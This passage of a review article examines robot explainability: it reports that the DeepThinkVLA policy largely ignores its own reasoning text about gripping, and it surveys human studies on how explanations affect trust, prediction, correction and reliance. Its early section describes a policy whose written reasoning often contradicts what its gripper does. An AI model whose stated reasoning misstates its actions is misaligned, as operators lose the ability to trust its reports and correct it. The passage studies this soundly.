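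For the arm, the text improved but the success rate didn't. Karnik and colleagues looked at how the gripper moved after the policy wrote that it would grasp or release something. Without TRUST, the fingers moved as stated within the next ten actions in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9% and didn't move noticeably in the rest. A lack of movement doesn't necessarily contradict the text, because the arm may have to reach the object first. It is harder to explain this way why the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened after the policy wrote that it would let go.

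They then replaced the text altogether, running 100 attempts per condition. DeepThinkVLA succeeded in 86% of attempts with its own reasoning, 89% with correct reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no reasoning at all. Reversing the stated action, for example from "grasp" to "release", also led to 91% success. None of these differences was statistically significant. The replacements changed some gripper commands, but not in the direction the words implied.

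Trinh and colleagues found that the same policy depended heavily on its chain, which seems to contradict this result, but they tested it under different conditions. They saw the largest effect when the instruction was wrong and only the chain named the right object, while Karnik and colleagues always left the instruction correct. With a correct instruction, Trinh and colleagues' swaps lowered performance by an average of about 8 points across the four groups of tasks, and Karnik and colleagues could rule out only effects larger than about 10 points.

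DeepThinkVLA most likely uses its chain to identify the object when nothing else identifies it, and makes little use of the chain's statements about its grip or next movement. If so, an operator might be able to redirect the arm by changing "bowl" to "bottle" in the chain. But if the chain contained a false statement that the arm was already holding the bottle, the operator couldn't rely on correcting it to make the arm try again.

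## Do explanations help people predict, correct and judge robots?

An operator who wanted to redirect DeepThinkVLA by editing its reasoning chain would have to find the right word before the gripper closed. Only experiments with people can show whether operators could do this. The papers that introduced labelled axes, Dot-to-Dot and DreamCell contain no such experiments, so most of the evidence comes from studies of other displays. Participants in those studies had quite different tasks: rating their trust in a robot, predicting its next action, correcting it, or judging whether it would succeed.

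### Trusting a robot that opens medicine bottles

Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *A tale of two explanations*, taught a robot to open medicine bottles, including some with safety caps. They recorded 64 demonstrations with a glove that measured the hand's pose and forces, and trained two models on the recordings. The first, a symbolic planner, learned which sequences of actions, such as grasp, push, twist and pull, tend to open a bottle. The second, a haptic model, learned to predict the next action from the forces on the gripper. The robot opened significantly more bottles when it combined the two models' predictions than when it used either model alone.

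In the experiment, 150 people watched two videos of the robot trying to open the same bottle, one a success and one a failure. The researchers assigned them at random to five groups. The first group saw only the videos. The second also saw a diagram of the planner's steps that changed as the robot moved, the third saw a picture of the forces on the gripper, and the fourth saw both. The fifth read a short summary at the end of each video, which said, for example, that the key actions were pushing and twisting the cap three times.

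Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a bottle. After that, they watched a new attempt with no display and repeatedly predicted which of eight actions would come next. The table compares each group with the one that saw only videos. The differences are in standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics.

| Display | Difference in trust | Difference in prediction accuracy |
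|---|---|---|
| Planner's steps, live | 0.59 (p = 0.027) | 0.77 (p = 0.004) |
| Forces on the gripper, live | not significant | not significant |
| Both, live | 0.63 (p = 0.019) | 0.85 (p = 0.002) |
| Text summary afterwards | not significant | 0.55 (p = 0.036) |

The live diagram of the plan increased trust, both alone and combined with the forces, and each version produced significantly more trust than the text summary. Edmonds and colleagues conclude that people need a symbolic explanation closely tied in time to what the robot is doing. The forces alone helped with neither measure, although the haptic model was important for opening the bottle with the most complicated lock. A designer who displayed whichever component contributed most to the robot's success could therefore choose one that people can't use.

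The evidence on trust is weaker than the evidence on prediction. The five groups can be compared in ten pairs, and the p-values aren't corrected for that many comparisons. Under the strictest common correction (Bonferroni), a difference would need a p-value below 0.005. The prediction gains from the two displays that included the plan would meet that threshold, but none of the differences in trust would.

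### More trust and well-placed trust

All five groups watched the same robot succeed once and fail once, so the higher ratings from people who saw the plan were an improvement only if the other groups had underestimated the robot. The study did not compare the ratings with the robot's actual success rate.

Trust is well placed when people rely on a robot for tasks it is likely to complete and watch it closely during the others. Suppose a robot succeeds in nine of ten attempts at moving cups but only three of ten at moving bottles. With display A, people leave it unsupervised 90% of the time for both tasks. With display B, they leave it unsupervised 90% of the time for cups but only 20% for bottles. Display A produces more trust, but over ten attempts at each task, an average of 7.2 failures would happen with nobody watching, compared with 2.3 for display B.

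Measuring only trust doesn't distinguish between these displays. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) found that people who were more satisfied with a robot's explanations also trusted the robot more, for all three kinds of explanation tested. But a false explanation can also satisfy people, who may then trust a robot that is about to make a mistake.

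Trust ratings can also change without a matching change in behaviour. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, had 286 people answer multiple-choice questions about short passages with suggestions from a virtual agent. Seven groups received different kinds of explanation and an eighth received none. People who rated the agent as more explainable trusted it more (p < 0.0001), but explanations made no difference to how often people followed its suggestions. Silva and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people were more likely to agree with a tool that gave explanations, even when the tool was wrong. Neither study used a robot, but agreeing with a wrong suggestion is comparable to letting a robot arm continue towards the wrong block.

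Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, measured trust by how willing participants were to concentrate on their own task while also supervising a mobile robot. During the first trials, people who had received an explanation of the robot's expected behaviour concentrated more on their own task, at the risk of neglecting the robot. The difference between the groups faded after several trials. The participants' survey answers didn't reveal these changes in trust, which is another reason to be cautious about ratings.

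The fading makes sense, because people who have watched a robot for a while can judge it by its record. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) followed trust during construction-style tasks and found that it depended mostly on the robot's performance, rising quickly after a success and falling sharply after a failure. An explanation probably affects trust most when the robot or the task is new. A misleading explanation would also do the most harm then, because people haven't yet seen how the robot fails.

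### Predicting what the robot will do

Asking people to predict an action avoids some of these problems because there is a right answer. Predicting a robot's actions is also different from trusting it, since someone can correctly predict that a robot will fail. In the bottle study, for example, the text summary helped people predict the robot's actions without significantly increasing their trust in it.

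In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested predictions in a simulated search-and-rescue task on a grid, where a medic treats victims and an engineer clears rubble. An engineer following a "rescue" strategy clears rubble as soon as it appears, while one following a "search" strategy explores every room first. The same move east can fit either, so a person who sees only the move may guess the wrong strategy.

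The method first trains a decision tree to imitate the agent. For any move, it finds the path through the tree that leads to that move, and a language model turns the path into an explanation. If the path checks only whether rooms are unexplored, the explanation can be that the agent is ignoring the rubble because it is still searching.

Twenty-nine university students predicted an agent's next move, read an explanation and predicted again. The explanations came from four sources: the new method, a template that listed the tests on the same path, a language model that had seen examples of the agent's behaviour but no path, and a human expert. The odds of a correct prediction (correct predictions divided by incorrect ones) with the new method were 4.0 times those with no explanation, 14.2 times those with the language model's example-based explanations, and 18.1 times those with the template.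 They did not differ significantly from the odds with the expert's explanations.

If people had been right half the time without an explanation, these ratios would mean they were right about 80% of the time with the new method, 22% with the explanations based on examples and 18% with the template. These percentages are only a guide, because the 50% is an assumption and the researchers' analysis adjusted for other factors. But they suggest that a bad explanation can make people less accurate than no explanation.

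The template did badly even though it contained the same path as the successful explanation. A list of tests on room numbers can describe the tree accurately and still leave people unable to work out what the agent is trying to do. The explanations based on examples had a different problem, which showed up in a separate check of 20 situations that fitted both strategies. The agent was searching in these situations, but GPT-4 never identified this from examples of behaviour and tended to assume that the agent would go straight to the rescue. When GPT-4 was given the tree's path, it was right 90% of the time.

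People's judgments about which explanations contained made-up information were not significantly related to which ones did. They also showed no significant preference for the new method's explanations over those based on examples, although the new method's led to far better predictions. In interviews, some acknowledged that an explanation didn't match the agent's strategy but liked it anyway because it could have been true of another agent. Asking people which explanation they prefer is therefore a poor way to find out which one helps.

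Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations may not reflect how the policy makes decisions, since the tree only imitates it. The tree also needs structured facts, such as which rooms are unexplored, and can't work directly from camera images.

Another way to help people predict a robot is to teach them its policy in advance. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) borrowed a method from mathematics lessons, where students learn by correcting wrong answers. The experiment used two grid worlds. In one, a taxi delivering a package had to weigh a longer route against the penalty for driving through mud. In the other, an agent could pick up a skateboard to reduce the penalty for each move.

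All 39 participants watched demonstrations and took short tests with feedback. One group predicted the agent's route in each test, another also explained their reasoning, and a third had to explain and correct a wrong route. The wrong routes came from common mistakes people made in an earlier study. Participants took a longer test straight away, and 30 of them returned for another one 24 to 36 hours later.

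None of Narayan's six hypotheses was supported. The groups did not differ significantly in how many routes they predicted correctly (p = 0.53 on the immediate test and 0.87 on the later one), in how much they felt they had learned, or in how taxing they found the task. The two groups that wrote explanations improved slightly between the tests while the other group got worse, but this difference wasn't significant (p = 0.59). Narayan takes it as a sign of better retention, though only eight of the 13 people who explained their own reasoning returned for the later test. The choice of grid world mattered much more than the teaching method. People made costlier mistakes in the skateboard world, where the costs were more finely balanced, so even a policy with only a few rules can be hard to learn from examples.

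### Correcting the robot

A robot that learns from demonstration may need to tell people what it hasn't learned. Suppose someone shows an arm how to carry a cup of coffee, keeping the cup upright but passing a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the distance doesn't matter or the person was too busy with the cup to control it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, express the problem by writing the probability that a person demonstrates a path τ as

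P(τ) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ))

Here φᵢ(τ) measures one feature of the path, such as its distance from the laptop. The weight θᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how consistently they attended to it during the demonstration. If βᵢ is close to zero, the demonstration looks the same whatever the value of θᵢ.

The robot looks for neglected features by measuring how much each one varies between demonstrations. People who are trying to keep a cup upright hold it at a similar angle every time, while its distance from something they aren't thinking about varies widely. The robot compares each feature's variation with the variation expected for attended and neglected features, tells the person which feature it is uncertain about, and asks for more demonstrations.

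Twelve people tried this with a real Franka arm, guiding it by hand while it carried a mug. The researchers told them in advance that the mug should stay upright, close to the table, and away from people and electronics. The robot asked for new demonstrations in three ways: with no guidance, after showing the path it would currently take, or after naming the feature it was uncertain about. Each person tried all three ways with two different features.

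The researchers measured, on a normalised scale, how much the new demonstrations improved the paths that the robot rated highest. Naming the feature improved the paths by 0.021 on average. They got worse by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after the robot showed its path. The advantage of naming the feature was significant in both comparisons (p < 0.001).

Much of this gain came from how the robot interpreted the new demonstrations after naming a feature. It assumed that the person had concentrated on that feature and gave more weight to what the demonstrations showed about it. Without that weighting, the paths got worse by 0.017 even when the robot had named the feature. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

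Naming the feature also changed what people paid attention to. Most said they had concentrated on the named feature. When they watched the robot's path instead, they often misidentified what the robot had failed to learn. Seeing a robot pass too close to a laptop doesn't necessarily tell people that the laptop is the problem. However, naming the feature did not significantly reduce the workload people reported, and only five of the twelve preferred it. Another five preferred to see the path, some because it gave them something concrete to fix.

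Merker and colleagues made sure the robot always named the right feature, so they could test the message separately from the robot's ability to diagnose itself. A wrong message could do harm by drawing the person's attention to the wrong feature, which the robot would then give extra weight.

People can also correct a robot in words after it fails. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a program to control a Franka arm. After the program runs, a vision-language model checks whether the arm reached each sub-goal. If it missed one, a person who watched the failure says what to change, for example to grasp the cup from the top. The language model then rewrites the program and saves the lesson in a library of skills for later tasks.

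Six people used the system to have the arm place a cup upright on a table and then a box upright on a shelf. With an empty library, the robot asked for help an average of 4.67 times per trial. With the library from the person's own earlier session, it asked 0.83 times (p = 0.036). When no new corrections were given on the box task, the robot failed for all six people without the library and succeeded for four with it. An exact test on those four changes gives p = 0.125, so the improvement could be due to chance. The library also seemed to need more than one correction. With it, the robot succeeded on the box task for all three people who had given at least two corrections on the cup task, but for only one of the three who had given a single correction.

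Human corrections contained information the system couldn't easily get by itself. On eight other tasks, with ten attempts at each, the arm succeeded 81% of the time after corrections from an expert and 38% after corrections from a vision-language model. Chen and colleagues give the example of an arm that lets go of an object too high above a surface because its depth camera gives wrong readings. A person can see the gap immediately, while a model that relies on the camera images may not.

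The robot in this study used sub-goals to decide when to ask for help. Participants decided what to say by watching the arm, so the results don't show that displaying a sub-goal helps people spot an error. They also gave their corrections after the robot had failed, which is too late if the failure can't be undone, as when a cup has broken rather than fallen over.

### Judging when to rely on the robot

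Someone deciding whether to leave a robot alone with a vase may care more about how often it drops things than about its next movement. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of information that could help: the robot's estimates of its success rate and most likely failure on the requested task, and its actual success rate and a typical failure on a similar task.

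The researchers recruited 112 people online and excluded 11. Each participant considered 16 household tasks, such as moving a bottle of tea to a fridge door, with every combination of the four kinds of information. They rated how confident and comfortable they felt and then watched a video of a real robot succeeding or failing.

People felt more comfortable about a task when the success rates were higher, as the researchers had hoped. Descriptions of failures did not make them more comfortable, but most people still found them useful (63% for estimated failures and 71% for failures on similar tasks). Information can be useful even when it makes people less relaxed, because someone who knows that the arm tends to drop things can be ready to catch a vase.

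Only the estimated success rate significantly improved predictions of whether the robot would succeed. People who had it were right 61.9% of the time, but they would have been right about 66% of the time if they had predicted success for every video. This is because the robots' average success rate was about 66%, and the researchers chose each video at random to match the success rate for its task. The 61.9% figure may understate how well people understood the estimates, because the researchers never asked for a yes-or-no prediction. They counted anyone who agreed that the robot would succeed as predicting success and everyone else, including people who were neutral, as predicting failure.

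Sheidlower and colleagues also found a hint of overconfidence. When people gave their highest confidence rating, the estimated success rate averaged only about 76%. The researchers had presented the robots' measured results as estimates, so these estimates were far more accurate than a robot's own forecast for an unfamiliar task is likely to be.

What people count as a failure also affects how much they rely on a robot. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed people videos of a robot picking up and placing objects. After each video, participants bet money on either the robot or a coin toss. Their willingness to bet on the robot fell more after it dropped an object or froze than after it picked the wrong object or put one in the wrong place. Some participants saw the wrong picks and placements as successes. Two successful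 videos afterwards restored participants' confidence.

Displays of symbols, sub-goals and plans should be best at revealing errors in which the robot moves smoothly to the wrong place. They would give little warning of a slip, but people notice slips without help.

### Which questions each display can answer

Researchers usually choose what to explain and then test whether it helps. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) first asked people what they wanted to know. They showed 100 people videos of robots cooking, cleaning and folding clothes, along with written reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out. The participants wrote 1,893 questions for the robots and rated how important it was that a robot could answer each one.

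The researchers sorted the questions into 12 categories. The table shows, for eight of them, how far each kind of display could provide an answer, assuming the robot really acts on what it displays. The entries for plans assume a formal planner with written preconditions and effects.

| What people asked about | Share of questions | Symbols | Sub-goals | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details of what the robot did | 21.4% | Objects and their properties, if it keeps a record | Where it was aiming, if it keeps a record | Steps it carried out, if it keeps a record |
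| What it can do | 12.6% | No | No | Whether its skills can reach a new goal |
| How well the task went | 10.7% | Only what the vocabulary covers | Whether it reached each sub-goal | Whether each step had its expected effect |
| Why it did something | 9.8% | Which property led to the choice | What a movement was for | Which later step needed this one |
| The state of the surroundings | 8.1% | Yes, within the vocabulary | No | Yes, for facts in the problem file |
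| How it knew something | 6.4% | Which label it gave, but not the evidence | No | No |
| What it would do if there were a problem | 6.1% | Change a concept and see which skill it picks | Change the scene and see where the dot goes | Change a fact and plan again |
| What it will do next | 4.3% | No | The next sub-goal only | All the remaining steps |

Plans cover the most categories, partly because a formal plan contains symbols and sub-goals. But many of the most common questions are about the past, and even a faithful display of the current sub-goal can't be used to answer them unless the robot saves what it displayed. A saved list of attempted subtasks, like TacitVLA's, would help.

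People rated questions about possible problems as the most important, with an average of 4.01 out of 5. These include what the robot would do if it dropped a piece of clothing and how it makes sure that it is folding correctly. To find out what the robot would do in a situation that hasn't happened, someone has to give the policy a made-up situation and look at its response, because a display only shows what the robot is doing now. Designers could offer this as a feature. With ConceptTree, for example, a person could switch "microwave door open" to "no" and see which skill the tree selects.

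"Why" questions, which explanation researchers have studied most, had the second-lowest average score, 3.58. The gap is modest, since every category scored above 3.5, and the choice of videos may have contributed to it, because most came from polished demonstrations in which little went wrong. People who had just seen a robot make a mistake, such as putting a plate in the bin, might care much more about why.

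The right display also depends on who is using it and whether they saw the robot work. Wachowiak and colleagues found that people with little experience of robots asked more about what the robot had done and the state of the room, while more experienced people asked more about how it made decisions and handled problems. Questions about what the robot did made up 36% of those prompted by written reports but only 16% of those prompted by videos, which already showed the details. Someone who comes home to a finished task needs a record of what the robot did, while someone standing beside it mainly needs to know what it will do next.

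### From videos and grid worlds to working beside a robot

Plans have more direct evidence from studies with people than the other two kinds of display. In the bottle study, the diagram showed the steps of a planner that helped choose the robot's actions, and people who had seen it predicted those actions better. In the replanning study, people also corrected a cleaning plan.

The evidence for symbols and sub-goals is less direct. The robot in Merker and colleagues' experiment named features in everyday words, but the researchers had defined those features by hand, so the experiment did not test whether people can interpret an axis that a network has learned. The closest evidence for sub-goals is the Pac-Man experiment, but the policy there did not use the strategic states as inputs. None of these studies asked people to predict what a robot would do from a generated picture or a dot like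 Dot-to-Dot's, or to interpret a feature found inside a VLA. Operators in Zawalski and colleagues' study did correct a reasoning chain, though they may not have needed to read it.

Results from grid worlds apply best to choices between a few named options. An agent on a grid can move in four directions and perhaps pick something up, and participants can study the whole map for as long as they like. A robot arm's next movement is described by a set of continuous numbers. An explanation that helps people predict "clear the rubble" might help them predict "pick up the cup", but there is little reason to expect it to help them predict which way the elbow will swing.

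Videos show real robots and realistic failures, but the people watching are safe and have nothing else to do. In the study of success rates, they could also rewind the videos. When Sheidlower and colleagues repeated part of that study with 14 people standing near a real arm putting soup cans on a shelf, most again found all four kinds of information useful. But they also worried about things the online participants hadn't emphasised, such as a can damaging a tiled floor or a failure hurting someone. People who could get hurt may want a warning about the arm's path more than an explanation of its goal.

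Attention is an even bigger difference. A worker beside a robot usually has their own job to do and can only glance at a screen. Rosenthal and Carter's participants were in a similar position, and an explanation initially made them watch the robot less. The live diagram in the bottle study might have the same effect, or people might be too busy to look at it. Participants in the bottle study only had to watch, and they made their predictions after the display was gone. The result therefore shows that they had learned how the robot works, but not whether they could use the diagram while the robot was moving.

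The two correction studies used real arms, which makes them more relevant to a workplace, but in both the robot waited for the person. Nobody had to notice a wrong sub-goal and stop the arm in the second or two before it reached the wrong object. To test whether a display helps people do that, researchers would have to give them their own work to do, make the robot choose the wrong target on some attempts, and compare how quickly people stopped it with and without the display. They would also need to count how often people stopped the robot when nothing was wrong, because people would also catch more errors if the display simply made them nervous.
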